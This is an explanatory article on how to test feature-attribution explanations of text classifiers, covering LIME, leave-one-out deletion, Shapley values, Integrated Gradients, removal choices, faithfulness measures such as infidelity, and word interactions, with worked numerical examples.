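# Testing local explanations of text classifiers: are the feature weights correct, and are the predictions robust?

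## Text classifiers, local explanations and word removal

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels. Companies use text classifiers to sort reviews into positive and negative, filter spam, route support tickets and flag documents that may breach a policy. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a particular review was classified as negative. A local explanation is meant to give the reason for one such prediction. For text, it is usually a list of words from the input, each with a feature weight, a number that represents how far the word pushed the classifier towards or away from the label.

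*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, gives a well-known example. A classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% of held-out posts right. The explanation for one post gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so the accuracy score could not reveal the problem.

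All of this depends on the weights being right. A method can give a large weight to a word that the classifier ignored, and a list of weighted words can look sensible to people (plausibility) without reflecting what the classifier used (faithfulness). The prediction itself may also flip when someone makes a typo or swaps in a synonym. Researchers test both the weights and the robustness of predictions by changing the text and running the classifier again.

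### The classifier as a function

Let $x$ be a text of $n$ words, $w_1, \dots, w_n$. A classifier $f$ maps $x$ to a probability for each label, and these probabilities sum to 1. Let $f_y(x)$ be the probability of label $y$. The prediction $\hat y$ is the label with the highest probability.

*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two different kinds of model that fit this definition. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which developers train further on labelled examples, end in a layer that produces one score per label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A large language model such as Llama instead outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To use it as a classifier, one puts the text in a fixed prompt, chooses a token to represent each label, and rescales those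 tokens' probabilities to sum to 1. Labels that take several tokens need a consistent rule for combining the tokens' probabilities. The prompt is part of $f$, so rewording it changes the classifier being explained.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) treats $f$ as a black box. It makes many damaged copies of the text, records what $f$ does with each, and fits a simple model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the procedure as the standard software runs it, on a text with $d$ distinct words:

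1. Draw a number $s$ at random between 1 and $d$, then pick $s$ of the distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of them. Record the result as a vector $z'$ of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each word still present.
2. Query the classifier on the damaged text $z$ and store the probability of the label under study. Repeat, by default until there are 5,000 samples.
3. Give each sample a weight $\pi_x(z)$ for its closeness to the original.
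4. Fit a linear model $g(z') = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z'_j$ to the stored probabilities.
5. Report the largest coefficients $\beta_j$ as the feature weights.

The fit in step 4 minimises a weighted squared loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 ,$$

where $f(z)$ is short for the probability of the label under study. To keep the explanation readable, Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words with non-zero coefficients at some $K$. They choose the $K$ words with the Lasso, a form of regression that drives small coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the coefficients by least squares. The software's default fit is ridge regression, which adds a mild penalty on large coefficients.

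Closeness depends only on how many distinct words are missing. With $s$ of $d$ words gone, the sample weight is

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bigl(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\,\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

and the bandwidth $\nu$ is 0.25 by default. For a text of 20 distinct words, a sample that lacks 5 of them gets a weight of 0.87, one that lacks 15 gets 0.14, and one that lacks 19 gets 0.008. "Local" is therefore a generous word. Because $s$ is uniform, the average sample has lost slightly more than half its vocabulary, and plenty of such fragments still count in the fit.

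LIME's explanations can depend strongly on the bandwidth $\nu$, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at $\nu \approx 0.1$ and positive above 0.2. They also proved that LIME gives sensible answers for some simple classifiers. If $f$ is linear in (suitably scaled) word frequencies, the LIME coefficient of a word is approximately the word's true coefficient times its scaled frequency in the text. Real classifiers are rarely that simple. A sum of separate word effects cannot express that "not" reverses "good", and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if $f$ is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation. A large error in the fit to the samples is some indication of this problem.

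### Other sources of weights

Leave-one-out deletion is the simplest alternative. Remove word $i$, leave everything else alone, and take the fall in the probability of the predicted label as the weight:

$$\phi_i = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x_{-i}).$$

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), an early study of this kind, instead used the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, and found the negative scores informative. For example, erasing "bonehead" from the positive review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" moved the model towards the correct label. The method handles redundant words badly. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and the probability of "positive" is 0.9 with either or both words and 0.5 with neither. Deleting just one of them leaves the probability at 0.9, so both get a weight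 of zero.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with that case. Start from an empty text and add the words one at a time, noting how much the probability rises as word $i$ arrives; then average over every possible order of arrival. In the invented review, whichever of the two words arrives first earns the full 0.4 and the other earns nothing, so each averages 0.2. If $v(S)$ is the probability when only the words in $S$ are present, the formula is

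$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words. The weights add up to the difference between the prediction on the full text and the prediction on the empty one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that, once one has fixed what absence means, no other additive weights combine this property with two further ones. An absent feature must get zero, and a word's weight must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. The exact sum runs over $2^n$ subsets, which is hopeless beyond about 20 words. Their approximation, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with a different $\pi_x$. For 20 words, it weights a text with 1 word left exactly as heavily as a text with 19 left (0.05 each),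 and a text with 10 left at about one millionth. LIME all but ignores the nearly empty texts to which Kernel SHAP gives so much say.

Gradient methods need no damaged copies. A neural network works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the words, and calculus gives the rate at which the output changes as each of those numbers changes. The trouble is that a function can level off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, though the input is responsible for the whole output. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

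$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_{\hat y}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha .$$

Here $x$ stands for the embedding numbers and $j$ indexes them. Summing over the numbers that belong to a word gives the word's weight. The weights sum to $f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x')$, so a user can check the arithmetic, and 20 to 300 steps along the line are usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of this difference. The usual baseline for text sets every embedding to zero, although Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that no actual text corresponds to it.

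Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are computed correctly. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally. The choice of baseline can also change the attributions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the product $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients gives each factor half the credit when the baseline is $(0, 0)$, but gives the second factor all of it when the baseline is $(1, 0)$.

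The choice of method depends on how much access you have to the classifier. LIME, leave-one-out and Kernel SHAP need only the probabilities it returns for the texts they submit, so they work through a commercial interface. Gradient methods need the model's internals, as do explanations built on attention weights, which determine how much a transformer network draws on each position in the text. Methods that don't use the internals can require many queries. Leave-one-out takes $n + 1$, and according to *Rule of Thumb* (2026), the default settings require 500 extra paid calls per explanation for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME. If the service returns only a label, leave-one-out is nearly useless, because most single deletions don't change the label.

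### Ways to remove a word

Every black-box method above relies on taking words away, and a word can go in several ways. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods differ in just three choices: how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they then examine, and how they boil the results down to a score. For text, the main options for removal are these:

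- Delete the word and close the gap. The text gets shorter, and every later word moves up a place.
- Put a placeholder where the word was. This may be the token that stands for unknown words, or the mask token that models such as BERT learned to fill in during their first phase of training.
- Set the word's vector to zero. In a classifier that works from raw word counts this is the same as deletion. In a neural network the position remains, occupied by a vector that belongs to no word.
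- Substitute another word, drawn from other texts or proposed by a language model.
- Block attention to the word. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this so that the other tokens keep their positions; it requires access to the internals.

Each way of removing a word can damage the text, and researchers disagree about which is harmless. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) recommends the mask token for large language models, arguing that it cancels the word's meaning without adding an artefact. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) rejects it even for BERT, because the token never occurs while a classifier is learning its task. The objection seems sound, since a token is neutral only if training has made it so. The same paper found that setting vectors to zero gave high weights to punctuation and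 to the word "to". It favours averaging over likely substitutes, but this can fail when the removed word is easy to guess. *Double Trouble* (2021) examined a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons for takeoff, where BERT can easily guess "hot" and "air" from the rest. A likely substitute for "hot" is "hot" itself, so the text barely changes and the weight comes out near zero. The weight stayed near zero when the experimenters scrambled the classifier's parameters, so it reflected BERT's guesses rather than the classifier.

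Deleting words and replacing them can lead to opposite verdicts on the same explanation. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Suppose an explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". If all the other words are deleted, the probability is 0.72, so the two words preserve 79% of the signal. If the other words are replaced with filler from elsewhere, giving "gorgeous a seductive an", the probability is 0.61, and the two words preserve 39%.

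Even a method's name does not specify how words are removed. Mardaoui and Garreau describe LIME as deleting words, while Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a version that replaces them with the unknown-word token. For a small attention-based classifier, they proved that this version gives a word a weight near zero whenever the network treats the word much as it treats the token, because a feature weight always compares a word with whatever took its place.

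### Two questions about one prediction

If deleting the word with the highest weight flips the label, this supports the explanation, because the word mattered as much as its weight implied. Whether the flip is a problem for someone relying on the classifier depends on the word. The label should change when "dreadful" is deleted from a one-line review, but not when "Posting" is deleted from a newsgroup message, since the message is still about the same subject.

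Whether the weights are right about this decision is a separate question from whether the decision holds when the text changes in ways that should not matter. Either can have a good answer while the other has a bad one. In the newsgroup case, the weights may be perfectly accurate, but the decision they describe depends on a header. In the invented review with "superb" and "wonderful", the decision stays the same when either word is removed, yet leave-one-out gives both a weight of zero, as if neither had played any part. Checking the weights requires only the classifier's outputs, even if the prediction is wrong, but to check the decision someone must establish that the altered text still deserves the same label.

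## What it means for a feature weight to be correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate an explanation's faithfulness to the classifier with its plausibility to people. For example, a newsgroup classifier might check only for the word "Host", and output "atheism" if a post contains it and "Christianity" if not. For a post that contains "Host", "God" and "evidence", the correct explanation puts all the weight on "Host", even though this looks like a software fault. An explanation that puts all the weight on "God" and "evidence" looks sensible but is wrong, because the classifier ignores both words.

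Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Words that people have marked as evidence are also unsuitable, because they record what a person would have used. Checking whether explanations improve users' decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting had nothing to do with the classifier's reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could do real harm in court, and may be the worst case, if a judge mistakes it for the model's real reasoning in predicting that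 a defendant will reoffend.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers have mostly treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, and have mostly shown that methods lack it. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind their tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is therefore unfaithful.
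- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Tests that delete the highest-weighted words depend on this.

All three are doubtful as general claims. Two programs can compute the same function in different ways, and words interact, as "not" and "good" do. A critic can therefore find a counterexample to almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg also think failures are unavoidable because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. For example, a text of 20 distinct words has about a million subsets, and the classifier may give each a different probability. Twenty feature weights cannot reproduce all these probabilities unless each word's effect is independent of the others.

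Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input. A method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but useless for question answering, or reliable only for some kinds of input. They left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness. Measuring it by the gap between a word's weight and its true contribution is difficult because a word can have several true contributions.

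### One review, several correct weights

Take another review with two redundant words, "great" and "superb". The classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 if either or both are present, and 0.1 if neither is. As with "superb" and "wonderful", leave-one-out gives each word 0, while the Shapley values split the rise of 0.8 equally, at 0.4 each. One can also fit a linear model to all four subsets of the two words, with equal sample weights. The coefficient of a word is then the average probability over the subsets that contain it, minus the average over those that don't:

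$$\beta_{\text{great}} = \frac{0.9 + 0.9}{2} - \frac{0.9 + 0.1}{2} = 0.4 .$$

Each number is the correct answer to a different question. Deleting only "great" leaves the probability unchanged, so 0 is correct for the effect of that deletion. If the two words split the credit for raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, 0.4 each is a fair split. The linear coefficient is the average effect of adding "great" when "superb" has a 50% chance of being present. Another possible weight is 0.8, the increase in probability from adding "great" to a review that has neither word.

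The Shapley value and the linear coefficient are equal here only because there are two words. If we add "brilliant" as a third word with the same effect, the Shapley value of each word falls to $0.8/3 \approx 0.27$. The linear coefficient falls to 0.2, because a word now changes the prediction only when both of the others are missing, which is true of one in four subsets of the other two words.

The same ambiguity affects explanations that pick out words without giving them numbers. If the explanation is just "great", deleting that word leaves the probability at 0.9, which suggests it is irrelevant. But deleting "superb" instead, so that only "great" remains, also leaves the probability at 0.9, which suggests that "great" is all that matters. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of three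 common faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to the explanations, which don't specify whether the prediction depends on the chosen words or whether those words are enough to produce it.

*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) compares LIME with Anchors, a method that looks for the shortest set of words that keeps the label the same at least 95% of the time while it blanks out other words at random. One classifier in the paper returned "positive" if a review contained "good", or if it contained both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gave "good" the largest weight and gave "not" and "bad" smaller, equal weights. Anchors reported only "good", although Lopardo and Garreau had expected the two methods to highlight the same words. Neither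 result is wrong, because all three words play a part in the rule and "good" is sufficient by itself.

Another of their results is harder to defend. When the rule required both "very" and "good", Anchors dropped "very" from the explanation once the review contained it five times instead of four. Anchors blanks out each occurrence with probability 1/2, so all the copies vanish 6.25% of the time if there are four and 3.1% of the time if there are five, and the method tolerates 5%. The classifier still requires "very" in both cases. The explanation is technically correct about random blanking, but that is probably not what anyone wants to know.

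### The case that every weight rests on assumptions

Sarpong and Commey hold that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An additive weight is a share of a difference between the prediction on the actual input and the prediction on some reference input.
2. To compute the shares, one must choose the reference, decide what it means for a feature to be absent, and decide which altered inputs to consider. Some methods instead pass a score backwards through the network, and these need a rule for dividing it up.
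3. The classifier does not settle these choices.
4. Different choices can give different weights for the same prediction, even if nobody has made a mistake in the calculation.
5. A weight therefore has a meaning only relative to the choices behind it.

The choices matter, since the weights for $x_1 x_2$ changed with the baseline. The classifier may not leave all of them open, because its training can make some baselines unsuitable. But training rarely leaves only one suitable baseline, and it cannot determine whether someone wants to know about deleting one word or several, so the conclusion seems right to that extent.

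Disagreement between methods with different choices can reflect the model as well as the choices, so Sarpong and Commey go too far when they attribute it to the choices alone. If a classifier only added up separate word effects, leave-one-out, Shapley values and the linear fit would all give the same weights, provided they removed words in the same way. Weights for "great" and "superb" differ across the methods because the two words interact in the classifier.

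### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some kinds of weight can be worthless for a particular purpose. Suppose a user wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature moves a little from its current value, for instance whether the output rises or falls. The user has nothing to go on but the feature weights. The theorem has four conditions:

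- **Completeness.** The weights sum to the output for this input minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's weight depends only on its own function.
- **A baseline outside the range in question.** The feature varies continuously over an interval that contains the user's range and extends beyond it. The baseline puts some probability on the part of that interval outside the range.
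- **A rich class of models.** For each behaviour the user wants to tell apart, the class contains every model that behaves that way inside the range and is continuous and linear in two pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the weights can tell two behaviours apart better than guessing:

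$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1 .$$

Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities that the rule correctly recognises each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all models with that behaviour. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both.

The proof relies on completeness, which ties the weights to the model's output at a baseline that may be far from the input. With a single feature, an input of 1, a baseline of 0 and $f(1) = 0.9$, the weight is $0.9 - f(0)$. Changing the function near 0 can therefore give the weight any value without changing the function's behaviour near 1. As a result, a function that is increasing at 1 and a function that is decreasing there can both get a weight of 0.8.

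This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that weights are more reliable for trained models. They proved that for a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the weight has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for suitable baselines. They also trained neural networks on eight datasets and tried to infer the networks' local behaviour from the weights. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

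None of the eight datasets was text. The proof is for continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it carries over to discrete features that take more than a few values. A feature that records whether a word is present takes only two values, so the theorem as stated does not cover word deletion, but a similar problem arises. In a text of two words, the Shapley value of a word is the mean of its effect alone and its effect when the other word is present. Because a value of 0.4 fixes only that mean, deleting the word from the full text could lower the probability by as much as 1 or raise it by as much as 0.2.

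The theorem limits what anyone can infer from feature weights such as those produced by SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but both of these methods satisfy completeness and linearity. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then querying the model directly. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a model responds to any of ten features, catching over 90% of real effects with no false alarms, if the output cannot change too abruptly. Testing the effect of deleting a single word takes only one extra query.

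### How far methods disagree in practice

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on the same predictions: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For text, they trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads words in sequence, to sort news sentences into four topics. They took the 11 words with the largest weights under each method, about a quarter of an average sentence. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of these words.

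That measure is harsh, because if one list is the other moved down a place, the two share ten of their eleven words and still score zero. Other measures gave better but still not reassuring figures. Even two closely related gradient methods had only 61% of their top words in common. Over all words, the rank correlation between LIME and the other methods was 0.4 to 0.6, and for Kernel SHAP it was 0.2 to 0.4.

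Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such disagreements. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They can't determine from the measurements which method to believe. The six methods differ in what they compare the text with and how they alter it, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong.

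### Stating the intervention first

If every feature weight is relative to assumptions, correctness may seem undefined, because a developer could defend any bad explanation by finding a question that it happens to answer correctly.

The way to avoid this is to state the question before looking at the weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a family of interventions $\mathcal{I}$ and a tolerance $\xi$. The weights must predict the effect of the interventions to within the tolerance:

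$$|\Delta(I) - \hat\Delta(I)| \le \xi \quad \text{for every } I \in \mathcal{I}.$$

Here $\Delta(I)$ is the change in the output that occurs, and $\hat\Delta(I)$ is the change that the weights imply, worked out without running the model on the altered input. (Madsen and colleagues also require that the model's training covered interventions of this kind.) If the interventions are deletions and the weights are additive, $\hat\Delta(I)$ is the sum of the deleted words' weights. For "great" and "superb", this gives:

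| Words deleted | Actual fall | Fall implied by leave-one-out | Fall implied by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "superb" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| both | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Leave-one-out is exact for single deletions but off by 0.8 for the joint deletion, while the Shapley values are off by 0.4 for single deletions and exact for the joint one. If the family contains all three deletions and the tolerance is 0.1, both methods fail, as would any other pair of weights. Even the best pair, which gives each word about 0.27, is off by about 0.27 on each deletion.

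This supplies the scale that Jacovi and Goldberg lacked. The degree of faithfulness is the smallest tolerance that the weights can meet over a stated family. If the family includes all three deletions, that tolerance is 0.8 for leave-one-out and 0.4 for Shapley values. (Infidelity, a related measure, averages the squared gaps instead of taking the largest.) Defining faithfulness this way also means that an explanation can fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, requires that any check be able to refute the explanation.

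A definition based on outputs gives up part of the original idea. If two classifiers return the same probabilities for every text, the same weights are equally correct for both, even if the classifiers compute those probabilities differently. This seems acceptable for feature weights, because people mostly use them to judge what would happen if the words were different. Learning about the steps inside the network requires another kind of evidence.

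The definition also leaves open which family of interventions to use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the explanation is for, and they give an example from lending. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but add nothing separately. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant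 no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their individual effects would fix this notice, but that method would fail if either of two factors alone were enough to trigger a penalty, just as leave-one-out fails for "great" and "superb". With a text classifier, a user who wants to know which single word to change in a rejected post should test single deletions, but a developer who suspects that the classifier relies on "Posting", "Host" and "Re" should delete all three together.

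## Comparing a weight with the change that removal causes

The most direct test of a weight is to remove the word and see whether the prediction changes by the amount of the weight. The LIME tutorial applies this test to one of the newsgroup posts. The classifier, a random forest that averages the outputs of 500 decision trees, gives the post a probability of 0.414 of being about Christianity, so it correctly predicts atheism. LIME's largest weights for the Christianity label are −0.157 for "Posting", −0.132 for "Host" and −0.097 for "NNTP", all words from the post's header.

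If these weights are right, removing "Posting" and "Host" should raise the probability by 0.157 + 0.132, or about 0.29. It rises by 0.27, to 0.684, which is enough to flip the label. The tutorial also gives the sum of the two weights as "about 0.27", which makes the match look closer than it is. That figure may come from an earlier run with slightly different weights, since LIME samples at random. The gap of 0.02 is still small. However, the test checks only the sum, and weights of −0.29 and 0 would have passed equally well, so checking each weight requires removing each word on its own.

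Another problem is that the tutorial's way of removing the words is not equivalent to deleting them from the text. The forest receives each post as a vector with one entry per vocabulary word. Each entry starts as the word's TF-IDF score, which is high if the word is frequent in this post and rare in others. The software then scales the vector so that the squares of its entries sum to 1. The tutorial sets the scaled entries for "Posting" and "Host" to zero and leaves the rest alone. Deleting the words from the text would also change the other entries, because the software would scale the vector without those words. If the deleted words account for a share $H$ of the sum of squares, every other entry grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-H}$, which is an increase of 1% for $H = 0.02$ and 15% for $H = 0.25$. Each tree compares entries with thresholds, so a larger entry can send the post down a different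 branch.

LIME produced the weights by deleting words from the text, but the tutorial tests them with a different operation. This probably makes little difference for this post, but in general the test should repeat the removal that the weights describe, including how it handles repeated words. According to the software guide *Understanding lime*, LIME removes a repeated word one occurrence at a time or all at once, depending on whether the classifier uses word positions. A weight for one occurrence of "good" does not determine the effect of deleting all five.

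### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, extend this test from one removal to many. They define infidelity as the mean squared gap between the change that the weights imply and the change that occurs:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top \phi - [\,f(x) - f(x - I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

For word deletion, $x$ is a list with a 1 for each word in the text. The perturbation $I$ has a 1 for each deleted word and a 0 for each kept word, so $x - I$ represents the remaining text. The product $I^\top\phi$ is the sum of the deleted words' weights, which is the fall in $f$ that the explanation implies, and $f(x) - f(x-I)$ is the actual fall. The distribution $\mu$ gives how often each deletion occurs in the test, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and a perfect score is zero.

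Suppose a classifier is given the three-word review "funny, not dull". It starts from a probability of 0.5 for "positive", adds 0.4 if "funny" is present, and subtracts 0.4 if "dull" is present without "not", so the full review gets 0.9. Leave-one-out gives "funny", "not" and "dull" weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0, while their Shapley values are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2.

| Words deleted | Actual fall | Fall implied by leave-one-out | Fall implied by Shapley values |
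|---|---|---|---|
| "funny" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "dull" | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| "funny", "not" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "funny", "dull" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "not", "dull" | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| all three | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If $\mu$ covers only the three single deletions, the infidelity is 0 for leave-one-out and $(0 + 0.04 + 0.04)/3 \approx 0.027$ for the Shapley values. If it covers only the three pairs, the order reverses, with 0.053 for leave-one-out and 0.027 for the Shapley values. If all seven deletions are equally likely, the infidelity is 0.046 for leave-one-out and 0.023 for the Shapley values.

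Yeh and colleagues proved that this happens in general, because each choice of perturbations has its own best explanation. Leave-one-out is best if the test deletes one word at a time, Shapley values if it deletes random subsets with the sample weights of Kernel SHAP, and the gradient if it makes tiny changes to one input number at a time. If the only perturbation is to delete the whole text, any weights with the right sum get a perfect score, including −1, 0.7 and 0.7 for "funny, not dull". A low infidelity can therefore mean little more than that the explanation method and the test remove words in the same way. In experiments on images, Yeh and colleagues found the lowest infidelity for two new methods, which they acknowledge was to be expected because they had designed both to minimise it.

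Weights that exactly match the effect of removing each feature alone can still be very wrong about other removals. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features and a score of 20, in which removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Weights of 12, 3, 2 and 1 have zero infidelity for these removals. But removing the last two features together lowers the score by 19, while their weights imply a fall of 3.

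An infidelity score also needs a baseline for comparison. Infidelity is in squared units, so 0.023 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15 in the probability. That would be poor for a classifier whose probabilities barely change when words are removed, since weights of zero would do better. Dividing the score by the infidelity of all-zero weights, which is the mean squared fall in probability, corrects for this. In the example, the mean squared fall over the seven deletions is 0.183, so leave-one-out leaves 25% of it unexplained and the Shapley values leave 12.5%.

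Yeh and colleagues also tested whether explanations with lower infidelity are more useful to people. They trained one model to recognise birds and frogs from a picture and another to recognise them from a caption beside the picture, then asked 16 people to infer from explanations which half of the image each model used. People were right 53% of the time with Integrated Gradients, which had an infidelity of 0.35, and 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity. But the perturbation in this test was to remove the left or right half of the image, and people had to distinguish between those same halves. The result supports choosing removals to fit the user's question and is weaker evidence about infidelity with other removals.

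### Interaction between words

A weight can disagree with the effect of a removal for several reasons, and they call for different responses. One is that the words interact, as "not" and "dull" do, or "great" and "superb" in the earlier review. To detect this, delete two words separately and then together, and compare the joint fall with the sum of the separate falls:

$$\Delta_{ij} - \Delta_i - \Delta_j .$$

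For "not" and "dull" this is 0 − 0.4 − 0 = −0.4. The calculation does not use the weights, so a value far from zero shows that the classifier itself is not additive for the two words. For the newsgroup post, "Posting" and "Host" are a natural pair to test, since they usually occur together in the header line "NNTP-Posting-Host". A text of 20 words has 190 pairs, but the six words with the largest weights have only 15.

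Interaction between words makes some error unavoidable, as it did with "great" and "superb". Regressing the actual falls on the lists of deleted words, with no intercept, gives the weights with the lowest possible infidelity. For "funny, not dull", the best weights over all seven deletions are 0.45, 0.25 and −0.15, and their infidelity is 0.014. The Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.023, so more than half of it is unavoidable.

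Some interactions between words appear when changes are measured in probability but disappear when they are measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two labels. Suppose two words each add 2 to the log-odds. Starting from even odds, one word raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and both raise it to 0.98. Deleting either word lowers the probability by 0.10, but deleting both lowers it by 0.48. In log-odds, deleting either word causes a fall of 2 and deleting both causes a fall of 4, so the words' separate weights add up to exactly their joint effect. Repeating the test in log-odds is therefore worthwhile before concluding that a classifier combines words in a complicated way.

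### What LIME's linear model recovers

LIME's weights can also misstate the effect of a small deletion, because its linear model is fitted to copies of the text with many words removed as well as copies with only a few removed. Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what the fit converges to for some simple classifiers, leaving aside the optional step that limits the number of words.

If the classifier outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and all others 0. Each weight equals the drop in the output when that word is deleted. LIME's explanation of a sum of classifiers is also the sum of their explanations. LIME therefore recovers any classifier whose output is a linear function of which words are present.

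For a classifier that is linear in TF-IDF scores, the approximation mentioned earlier leaves out a constant factor. Let $\lambda_j$ be the coefficient of word $j$ and $\varphi_j$ its TF-IDF score in the text. For a long text with no dominant word, and with all samples weighted equally, Mardaoui and Garreau found

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\,\lambda_j\,\varphi_j .$$

The true contribution is $\lambda_j\varphi_j$, so LIME ranks the words correctly but makes every weight about 36% too large. The excess comes from the rescaling that the tutorial's test avoided. When many words are removed, rescaling makes the remaining entries larger than in the original post, so each remaining word has more influence. In 100 runs on a text with 29 distinct words, LIME's default settings gave weights close to the values from this formula. Someone who tested these weights by setting vector entries to zero would find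 a consistent mismatch, even though the classifier is linear and LIME is working as intended.

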